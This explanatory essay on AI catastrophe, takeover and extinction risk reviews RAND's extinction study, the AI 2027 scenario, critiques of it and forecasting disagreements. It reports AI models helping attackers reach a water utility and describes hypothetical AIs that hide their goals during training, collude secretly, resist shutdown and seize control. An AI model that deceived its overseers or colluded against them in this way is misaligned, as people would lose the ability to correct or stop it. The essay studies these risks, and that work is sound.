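Cutting off a power company's customers requires more steps than stealing its files. Under industrial standards, the equipment that runs pumps and switches should be on its own network, which staff can reach from the office network only through a controlled gateway. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes two simulated utilities built this way. An attacker who gets through the gateway still has to understand the particular plant, overcome its safety devices and do damage before staff can take manual control.

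Intruders used Claude and GPT models to attack a water utility in the Monterrey area of Mexico and got into its office network. Claude identified on its own a system that might lead to the water controls, but the attackers failed to reach them, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*. Those models are now old, and the later version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's industrial simulation in three of ten runs, though the simulation had no active defenders. Planning such attacks seems easier than carrying them out. In a study by the security company Frenos, leading models produced workable plans about 90% of the time, but the plans sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access the attacker wouldn't have, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*.

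Equipment connected directly to the internet has no gateway to protect it. In October 2026, attackers took control of refrigeration in hundreds of French supermarkets and heated some units to 50°C, which spoiled food and reportedly started fires. Tom's Guide's *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water* says there is no confirmed evidence that AI was involved. The case shows how physical damage can spread when many sites leave similar equipment exposed. Power stations differ more from one another, so an attacker must repeat more of the work at each one.

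Hammer's review of official records found that no cyberattack had ever blacked out the American grid or contaminated American tap water. A 2024 attack in Texas made a water tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes. In Poland, an attack on the energy grid in December 2025 could have cut off 500,000 people if it had succeeded. America's mild record is partly due to attackers' restraint. American agencies say that Chinese state hackers had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years, preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. Cheap AI could give similar access to people with less reason to wait.

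Manual control has limited the damage so far. When attackers took over the controller of a Pennsylvania water station in 2023, the operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand. This gets harder as utilities automate. Remote control lets two people run a plant that once needed six, but two may not be enough to run it without computers.

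## Whether AI could take control or cause human extinction

The AI outcomes that worry people most are the ones nobody could reverse. Engineers can usually restore electricity after an attack, and even a disaster that killed millions would leave most people alive and governments in charge. A catastrophe kills or injures people on a huge scale, a takeover gives AI lasting control over the world's main decisions, and extinction leaves nobody alive. Either a catastrophe or a takeover can happen without the other. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed tens of millions of people without putting anyone in power, and conquerors have taken whole countries while killing few of the inhabitants.

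The three outcomes also require different abilities. An AI system needs to do great damage only once to cause a catastrophe, and it may be just a tool that a person is using. To take over, it has to keep control from people who want it back, but it might not need to kill anyone. To cause extinction, it has to reach everybody, including people on remote islands, and probably keep working after the people who run its power stations have died.

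### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is the most systematic study of whether AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of three started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They tried to disprove this by examining how AI might use three known dangers. They assessed only whether AI could succeed if it tried.

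The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team's conclusion on each danger:

- *Nuclear war.* They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if it launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.
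- *Disease.* They couldn't tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, and couldn't rule it out.
- *Deliberate heating of the climate.* They called this "a true extinction threat", because some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. But they weren't sure what AI would contribute.

The hypothesis therefore passed the first test and arguably failed the third, though mainly because of a danger that would exist without AI. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases would be enough, which is less than the plastic people make in a year. But someone would have to produce them without international monitors noticing.

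In the disease scenario, even a catastrophe could fall far short of extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To reduce the survivors to 4,000, an attacker would have to kill 99.5% of them, and many would have survived because they were hard to reach.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would fail to cause extinction unless it had all four of the following:

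1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions until it was too late
4. the ability to keep operating without people

The first requirement is reasonable for the three dangers the team studied, since nobody would make that much gas or hunt down isolated survivors by accident. It is less convincing in general, because people have driven many species extinct without wanting to, by taking over their habitat, and an automated industry that kept growing could do the same to people. The team also accepted that an attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one collapse would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

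### Control first, extinction later

A non-profit group that works on existential risk replied to the study within weeks. It argued that those who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands surrendered. An AI might likewise need only to show that resistance was hopeless. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any period, because nobody could stop it. The group also objected that the study covered only three methods, when a much more intelligent system might find others.

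The difficulty of killing everybody at once doesn't show that extinction is unlikely, because most of the obstacles that Vermeer's team found depend on people still being able to resist the attacker. Isolated communities are safe from a disease if nobody can reach them, but an AI that governed the whole world could spend centuries looking for them. It could also prevent inspectors from reporting a suspicious chemical plant, because they would work for the AI.

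The reply doesn't show that taking control would be easy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already overrun much of the country and was threatening to bomb another city. An AI would need something to make its threats equally believable, so the second requirement still applies. The fourth requirement also applies, though an AI in control could force people to keep its power stations running while it built replacements for them. Most of the Dutch also expected to live through the occupation, whereas people who expected an AI to kill them would have much less reason to surrender.

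The reply also makes the AI's motives more important, because an AI in secure control has no need to kill people in self-defence. Whether people go extinct then depends on what the AI wants and whether it would make any effort to leave them enough land and food.

### The takeover argument

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the most detailed account of how AI might get control in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of April 2025. In its "race" ending, an American company called OpenBrain keeps developing AI as fast as it can because a Chinese rival is only months behind. The argument has five premises:

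1. *Many capable copies.* Developers build AI that outperforms the best people at research, and run it in large numbers. In the scenario, 300,000 copies think at about 50 times human speed.
2. *Hidden aims.* Training gives the AI goals that its developers didn't intend, and it conceals them.
3. *Growing reliance.* People give the AI more authority because it is useful and they are afraid of falling behind. It advises senior officials, then manages much of the economy and helps to run the armed forces.
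4. *Robots built with consent.* Governments create special economic zones where the AI directs human workers in building automated factories. By the end of 2028 these are making a million robots a month.
5. *No effective opposition.* The American and Chinese AIs secretly agree to cooperate, and persuade their governments to replace them both with a joint successor, called Consensus-1, that serves the AIs' goals.

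If all five are true, AI controls the world's main decisions and people can't take them back. In the scenario, people probably lose their last chance of keeping control in December 2027. They live in great comfort for another two and a half years, until Consensus-1 finds that they are in the way and kills them with biological weapons and drones. The AI still depends on people for part of that time, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a misaligned AI could move against humans only once it had automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

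The second premise is about motives, and greater capability doesn't show that it is true. The usual argument for it comes from Ajeya Cotra, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises her 2022 version. She argues that a system that understands it is in training may learn to behave as its trainers want so that it is deployed, and seize power later. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's researchers notice signs of this, but an oversight committee votes 6–4 to carry on because the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese company is two months behind. A slightly more cautious committee would have stopped the AI at that point, however capable it was.

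The fourth premise requires very fast robot construction. A million robots a month is 12 million a year, more than the 5 to 10 million humanoids that Denain and Rivière thought plausible for 2030 if demand became almost unlimited. The scenario reaches that rate two years earlier because a superintelligence redesigns the robots and converts existing factories. If the robots took ten years longer, the rest of the argument could still hold, but people would have ten more years to notice the hidden aims.

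There is a little evidence on the fifth premise. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four RAND exercises in which participants played senior American officials during a huge cyberattack. A week into the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through the world's computers. Many said that current capabilities were insufficient and that an effective response might be almost impossible. They wanted faster analysis of AI systems, backup communications and a plan written in advance. But the agents' worldwide spread was built into the scenario, so the exercises are evidence about how prepared governments are, not about whether AI could spread that far.

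### Whether defences would improve too

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the last part of the story. He points out that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves hardly changes, even though people have cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

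His main example is disease. He estimates that cleaner air would cut transmission fourfold, immediate detection of infections threefold, and modest improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. Someone with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others when nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would reduce this to one or fewer and the disease would die out, but a tenfold cut would not be enough. The estimates are for existing diseases and assume that people install the equipment and obey quarantine, but they do show that the vulnerability in *AI 2027* could be reduced.

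Vitalik makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Software developers with very good AI could find the flaws in their code before releasing it. He says that if millions of superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code for essential systems, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes. People could also use their own, slightly weaker AI to check what a superhuman persuader told them. These defences needn't be perfect, because an AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

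He thinks large-scale defence is possible only if the leading AI does not control all the local police and security forces, cannot disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and does not control information so completely that nobody wants to prepare.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, replies that nobody in the scenario learns how to make an AI loyal to its users. By 2028, the leading companies have absorbed or defeated their competitors, so the same misaligned AIs would design the filters, the secure software and the personal advisers. They could make a show of funding defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. Secure computers wouldn't be enough either. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still lose a war against the robot armies built in America and China.

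Tom Davidson is more hopeful in the same discussion. He says human experts could list the best defences themselves and become suspicious if the AI left out an obvious one. He also thinks a trustworthy AI six months behind the leader could still be useful, since equipment takes years to install. Kokotajlo answers that people would disagree about whether an omission was sinister or a different judgement, and that a six-month lag could be fatal while AI was improving so fast. But he concedes that real events would probably be messier than a single clean strike, and that slower progress would leave more room for defence.

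Both sides mostly accept that good defences are technically possible, but they disagree about whether anyone would have a trustworthy AI, not far behind the leader, to build them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five companies are close to the frontier and each has a 30% chance of making its AI trustworthy. The chance that at least one succeeds is 83% if their chances are independent, but only 30% if they all use the same methods and so succeed or fail together. The AI researcher Abram Demski objects to relying on many competing companies for this reason, because they train their systems in similar ways on similar data.

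Misaligned AIs might also fail to cooperate with each other. Davidson suggests that one of them could report the others to people for a reward, and that people may be able to make more believable promises than an AI planning to break the law, because people have courts and contracts. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thinks people would probably not offer enough, even if a generous offer would save them. If he is right, the danger comes as much from people's reluctance to bargain as from the AIs' abilities.

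### Barriers between capability and permanent harm

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine what would have to go wrong for a dangerous AI capability to cause permanent harm, which they define as extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which people can't recover, or a lasting loss of human influence. They describe six barriers to such harm, and *AI 2027* includes a failure of each.

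| Barrier | How it can fail | In *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment | The system doesn't respect its designers' aims or limits | The AI develops its own goals |
| Evaluation | Tests miss a danger, or managers ignore the results | Researchers find warning signs but no proof |
| Containment | Operators grant too much access, or people act on harmful output | Officials and generals ask for more access |
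| Governance | A company or government goes ahead because its rivals will | The committee votes to continue |
| Intervention | People notice too late, or can't stop the system at an acceptable cost | Officials rely on the AI's advice |
| Preservation and recovery | Too few people, skills or institutions survive | The AI kills the survivors |

The barriers are not a fixed sequence, since someone who misuses an AI that follows instructions perfectly gets past the first without any failure of alignment. One cause can also weaken several barriers at once, as fear of a rival does in *AI 2027*, so multiplying six separate failure probabilities could make the total much too low.

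Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability of extinction, but they set out how to calculate the total:

P(permanent harm) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent harm without a catastrophe).

Here *Q* is the chance that people avoid every kind of permanent harm after a catastrophe. If, for example, the chance of catastrophe were 10% and *Q* were 99%, the first part of the sum would be 0.1%. A further 2% chance that people lose control for good without any catastrophe would bring the total to 2.1%. Better bunkers and food stores that raised *Q* to 99.9% would reduce the total only to 2.01%. RAND's findings about survivors bear on the first part of the sum, while its critics worry mostly about the second.

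*Q* can also fall when the world becomes safer. Suppose ten of 1,000 imagined futures contain a catastrophe, and nine of those catastrophes are recoverable while one ends in permanent harm, so *Q* is 90%. If better monitoring prevents eight of the nine recoverable catastrophes, *Q* falls to 50%, even though the number of futures that end in permanent harm is still one.

Claims that harm would be permanent need separate evidence, because a society that hasn't recovered after fifty years may still recover after two hundred. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore treat an AI's ability to cause severe disruption as the first step in arguing that the harm would be permanent.

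### Losing influence gradually

People could also lose control without any AI planning to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. People also steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things, but much of that influence also depends on their being needed.

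If AI becomes a cheaper substitute for people in nearly every role, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI deceives anyone and capabilities never jump suddenly. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which leaves fewer people able to do those jobs and makes employers need AI more. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, so a government that tries to protect human jobs faces growing pressure to stop.

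Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but control a shrinking share of the world's resources, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people's total income starts equal to the whole economy and grows by 3% a year, while the economy grows by 15%. After thirty years people have 2.4 times as much income as before, but only 3.7% of the total. They might be content with that, but if AI-run businesses had bid up the price of land and energy until people couldn't afford food, their disempowerment would be absolute.

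In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would let this happen without resistance. He points out that the feedback in such scenarios only makes things worse, whereas real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause major conflict before the AI arrives.

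This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but conflict could also make things worse, for example if it led each side to automate its army faster. Workers can do the most damage by striking while employers still need them, but that is also when the danger is least obvious. Most people might not see that they had lost their influence until they had little left.

People can hand over decisions without losing control. They already let pilots, judges and central banks decide things for them, and can change the arrangement if it goes badly. The process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* would be permanent only if people lost every practical way of changing it. Nobody has shown that this would happen, but elections and property rights alone wouldn't prevent it, because both depend on institutions that might come to rely on AI.

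### The least capability that would be enough

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, experts disagree about which abilities AI would need to escape human control and how advanced those abilities would have to be. Much of the disagreement is about different scenarios, because the abilities needed depend on what people do.

| Scenario | Least capability that might be enough | What else has to be true |
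|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe through misuse | Meaningful help for a malicious group | The group has materials and nobody stops it |
| Extinction by direct attack | RAND's requirements for control, deception and self-sufficiency | The AI, or whoever directs it, wants everyone dead |
| Takeover by a trusted AI | Superhuman research, hidden aims and ordinary political skill | People hand over authority and build the robots |
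| Takeover against strong defences | Enough to defeat defenders who have AI almost as good | The AI already commands large physical forces |
| Gradual loss of influence | Doing most work more cheaply than people | Opposition fails for decades |

The third row is the most disputed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) says its story would make sense even if the AI were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. That requires little persuasive skill, but the AI in the story also invents weapons and designs factories far beyond human ability. Vitalik would move the scenario to the fourth row, since he expects other people to have good AI too. Supremacy in AI production, the highest of Cotra's grades on Planned Obsolescence, requires much more capability, but at that level the AI could take over without having to compete for access.

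The scenario in the last row requires the least of any single AI system. AI would only have to be cheaper than people, not more capable, and no safety test of an individual model would detect the problem. But AI would have to be good at a very wide range of work, including physical work, whereas a system that was useless at cleaning or nursing could still help someone cause a catastrophe.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a route that needs no deception, in which people deliberately release a highly autonomous AI. The AI would not have to escape, but it would still have to acquire money, computers and machines, and keep them while people tried to shut it down.

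## Why the estimates stay apart after long argument

People who disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction have spent weeks trying to persuade each other, with little effect. The best-documented attempt was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023, as Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The results appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025.

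The institute recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1% in a tournament the year before. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well, whom it expected to put the chance above 10%. For eight weeks they debated online and met in pairs for video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

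The main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or annual world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
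| Powerful AI (better than humans at thinking in over 95% of economic domains) by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Little of the small change in forecasts came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously.

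Each group could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. AI is not unusual in having disagreements that persist after long argument. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

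### Four disagreements about what powerful AI would do

Both groups thought powerful AI was about 90% likely this century, so they disagreed mainly about what would follow. Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of the disagreement.

One reason the estimates stay apart is that the sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about how long AI would take to get from "powerful" to far beyond humans in every domain that matters. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics and slow adoption. The concerned group expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, and thought an AI could act through people and computers without robots.

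The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to extinction. Many of the concerned participants relied on *instrumental convergence*, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. The sceptics accepted that this could happen but saw no compelling reason to think it likely. The groups' estimates differed much more for extinction that an AI causes deliberately than for extinction through human misuse of AI. For deliberate extinction by 2100, the concerned group's median was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For misuse, the medians were 0.5% and 0.03%, about a 17-fold difference.

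The two sides also disagreed about whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI. One sceptic pointed to Iqaluit, a town of nearly 10,000 people in northern Canada that is reachable only by air or sea. Another noted that about three-quarters of Papua New Guinea's people live in rural areas by subsistence farming, so if they alone survived, the world would still have more than seven million people. The concerned group replied, much as RAND's critics did later, that an AI could first change the world so that few people lived out of reach, and might find methods that nobody had thought of.

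This difficulty explains only part of the gap. The institute also asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, which doesn't require finding the last survivors. The two groups' medians were 1% and 32%, a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold for existential catastrophe.

Finally, they disagreed about how well society would respond. The sceptics expected early harm to provoke a strong reaction, and one compared humanity to an immune system. The concerned group pointed to the weak response to climate change and the near misses with nuclear weapons. One sceptic admitted that his forecast was low partly because safety researchers' high forecasts led them to work on the problem, so he would have less reason to hold it if everyone else adopted it.

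The groups were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms, including a halving of the population or a large fall in human well-being. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of at least one of these within a thousand years was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. The concerned group placed most of its 40% before 2100, while the sceptics spread their 30% over the whole period.

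### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger question. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. The crux that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation in the real world.

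Rosenberg and colleagues work through the effect on a typical pair, whom they call Blake (a sceptic) and Yael (concerned).

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Forecast of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Forecast if the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Forecast if the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

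A yes would push them further apart, and a no would bring them closer together, mostly by reassuring Yael. Combining their two views gives yes a 22.2% chance, so the expected gap is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

about one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure of disagreement, which puts the reduction at about 5%.

The figure is so low because a consistent forecaster's estimate today is already the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If Blake and Yael had agreed on the chance of a yes, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points. The question narrows it only because Yael thinks a yes is more likely than Blake does. A crux that resolves by 2030 can therefore narrow the expected gap only to the extent that people disagree about what will happen by 2030, and these groups disagreed mostly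 about what would happen later. By the same rule, a sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of moving to 1% or higher.

Evidence could reduce disagreement by more than that 5%. For another pair, answering the same question would remove 23% of it. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%. The institute also didn't ask how people would react to several surprises at once, which might change their forecasts much more than any single one.

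Some news would move people's estimates in opposite directions. Ten of the 22 participants thought a year of world economic growth above 15% by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that dangerous AI was close, and others as a sign that people could control very capable AI. Agreeing about explosive growth might therefore do little to reduce their disagreement about extinction.

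### Which past events count as comparable

Forecasters often start from a *reference class*, a set of past events that seem comparable, and ask how often the outcome they are forecasting occurred. The sceptics mostly compared AI with earlier technologies, which took decades to spread and often attracted predictions of disaster that didn't come true. The concerned group compared it with the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, whose arrival on most continents was followed by the extinction of many large mammals.

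The comparison with earlier technologies leaves out that none of them could make plans of its own. Comparing AI to the humans who hunted mammoths also has a gap, because mammoths did not train those humans and could not switch them off. People can also disagree about the number a comparison implies. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. A sceptic cited the Y2K computer bug as an example of exaggerated fear, but programmers spent years fixing it, so it may be a better example of people responding to a warning.

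Suppose, with invented numbers, that comparing AI to a new species implies a 30% chance of catastrophe by 2100 and comparing it to earlier technologies implies none. Someone who forecasts 20% then gives the species comparison a weight of two-thirds, and someone who forecasts 0.12% gives it a weight of 0.4%. To forecast 0.12%, the sceptics have to be very confident that the species comparison is wrong or won't apply this century.

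People with lower estimates could object that if a small weight on a frightening comparison can dominate a forecast, then anyone who took a few dozen past doomsday predictions slightly seriously would have expected the world to end long ago. This is a fair objection to adding up scare stories, but it doesn't establish how much weight this comparison deserves.

### Who has to prove what

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics meant the claim that humans, after surviving for hundreds of thousands of years, would soon die out, and the concerned group meant the claim that humans would continue to live safely alongside something much more intelligent.

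A sceptic lists what must go wrong for humanity to die out, which one concerned participant called "default-success" thinking. If four things must go wrong and each has a 20% chance, the risk is 0.16%. A concerned person lists what must go right for humanity to survive, which the same participant called "default-failure". With four such steps, each 95% likely, humanity survives 81% of the time and the risk is 19%. These figures are invented and none looks extreme, but the resulting risks are close to the two groups' medians.

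The choice of list also determines whether futures that nobody has thought of count as survival (default-success) or extinction (default-failure). In one recorded call, a sceptic said the world was too complex to unfold as the theories predicted. The concerned participant asked why complexity should make human survival more likely, since a random rearrangement of the universe's atoms would leave nobody alive.

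Neither argument is convincing as it stands. The future starts with eight billion people trying to stay alive, so it isn't a random rearrangement. But complexity protects people only if nothing more capable than them is working against them, which is the point in dispute.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance rather than randomness, so a single probability can mislead. For example, if a six-sided die has a star on one side, no star on two sides, and three sides that nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6. Similarly, someone who counts only the dangers that evidence supports will give an estimate of AI risk near the bottom of the range, while someone who counts every danger that nobody has ruled out will give one near the top. Part of the gap between 0.12%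 and 20% may come from people answering these two different questions.

### How far to trust a long argument

The sceptics put little trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum defended them, saying that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. The reader thought that an argument probably isn't good enough to be an exception if it fails to persuade intelligent people chosen for their forecasting record. Real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would have changed the sceptics' forecasts much more than further theory.

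Another reader thought the concerned group's argument had to be longer. People who expect the future to resemble the past can point to the past, but people who expect a break with it have to explain why. One participant denied that the argument was long. In his view, people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, they are making progress, and they don't know how to control what it will want.

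The concerned group's best defence is that waiting for a demonstration is safe only if people survive it. Survival seems likely when the demonstration is of an ability such as hacking, which evaluators can test in a simulated network. It is much less clear when an AI conceals its aims until it is in a secure position. The sceptics can answer that nobody could ever produce evidence of an undetectable danger, so anyone could claim one about anything. Both points seem partly right, which may be why neither group could persuade the other with them.

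### Sorting public arguments by type

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026) studies the same dispute by using three language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. Two models separately broke each guest's argument into premises, and a third combined their results. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments in pairs and looked for *root* disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others.

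The table shows the results for existential risk. The examples come from two guests, the optimistic AI researcher Yann LeCun and the pessimistic computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

| Type of premise | Example | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Personal AI assistants will block persuasive attacks by other AIs | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves | 10.7% | 25.7% |
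| Factual | Countermeasures have followed past technological breakthroughs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | Permanent control of superintelligence is like a perpetual-motion machine | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes or forecasts, and only a ninth concerned values. LeCun and Yampolskiy both consider extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure. Koçak and colleagues summarise the wider dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists see AI as something engineers design and can therefore control, while pessimists expect it to develop abilities and faults that nobody foresaw.

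In arguments about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts, mostly whether new work would replace the old as it has before. Values and definitions seemed to matter more in arguments about AI companions, but there were too few of those arguments to be sure.

These results come from guests on one podcast, who are not a representative group. Speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer many of them. Human reviewers found almost no errors in a sample of 200 extracted arguments, but they did not check the later sorting of disagreements. The 9,182 pairs on existential risk also come from only 193 separate conclusions, although the paper's margins of error account for this.

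More importantly, the five categories don't cover disagreements about how to reason. Two people might find every premise of an argument plausible and still disagree about whether to trust a conclusion that depends on all of them. The categories also don't separate out disputes about which events are comparable. The models classified it as a factual question whether past countermeasures are a good guide to disasters that people can't recover from, though no record of the past could settle it. Koçak and colleagues are probably right that the disagreement is not mainly a conflict of values, but more evidence about causes might not end it.

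The data allow a rough check on the complaint about long arguments. Across all the AI topics, pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The difference is less than half a premise, so anyone who rejects the pessimists' arguments for their length should be almost as suspicious of the optimists' arguments.

### How past forecasts turned out

Neither side has clearly been better at predicting AI, so past accuracy is not a strong reason to trust one over the other. The 2022 tournament that supplied the sceptics asked when an AI would first win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. A follow-up that September found that both groups had greatly underestimated progress.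 According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters had given a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that were later achieved.

The adversarial collaboration asked about much harder mathematics. Participants estimated the chance that by 2030 AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved Hilbert problem or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. The median sceptic said 20% and the median concerned participant 10%. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported that month. Both groups had thought such a result unlikely, though the sceptics' median was closer. Participants spent about ten minutes on each forecast, so the difference between the groups may not mean much.

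AI's solution to the problem astonished mathematicians, but it gave neither group much reason to reconsider, because both had indicated in advance that it would hardly change their forecasts. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group's figures were 20% and about 24%.

Superforecasters have since become less cautious about capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach 80% success by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Both groups were probably still too cautious about the near future. They expected AI to manage tasks of about three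 and a half hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR had already measured Mythos Preview at just over three hours.

People who forecast AI capabilities accurately may still misjudge harm, because a forecast of harm also depends on every step from capability to harm. Forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark results, but they expected AI to help beginners in Active Site's laboratory trial far more than it did. Someone who had raised every forecast in response to the benchmarks would have been even further off about the trial.

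Mistakes about timing still matter for people who think the risk is low because AI will develop slowly. The median sceptic gave the wider set of bad outcomes a 7.6% chance before 2100 and a 12% chance in the following century. If AI arrived a hundred years earlier than they assumed and nothing else changed, the chance before 2100 would be roughly 20%. But a sceptic who expects AI to have harmless goals, or people to respond well, has much less reason to change their forecast when AI solves a mathematical problem earlier than expected.

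No one has a track record of forecasting extinction. In one large forecasting project that established superforecasters' accuracy, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. Success on such questions is good evidence of careful judgement, but much weaker evidence that someone can forecast an unprecedented event that might happen decades from now.

### Selection, peers and money

The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the 170-fold gap is weak evidence of how divided experts are in general. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%, an eightfold difference. How people came to be in each group probably also affected the group's views. People already worried about AI are more likely to become safety researchers, and selecting forecasters for their record on short-term questions may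 favour people who expect little change.

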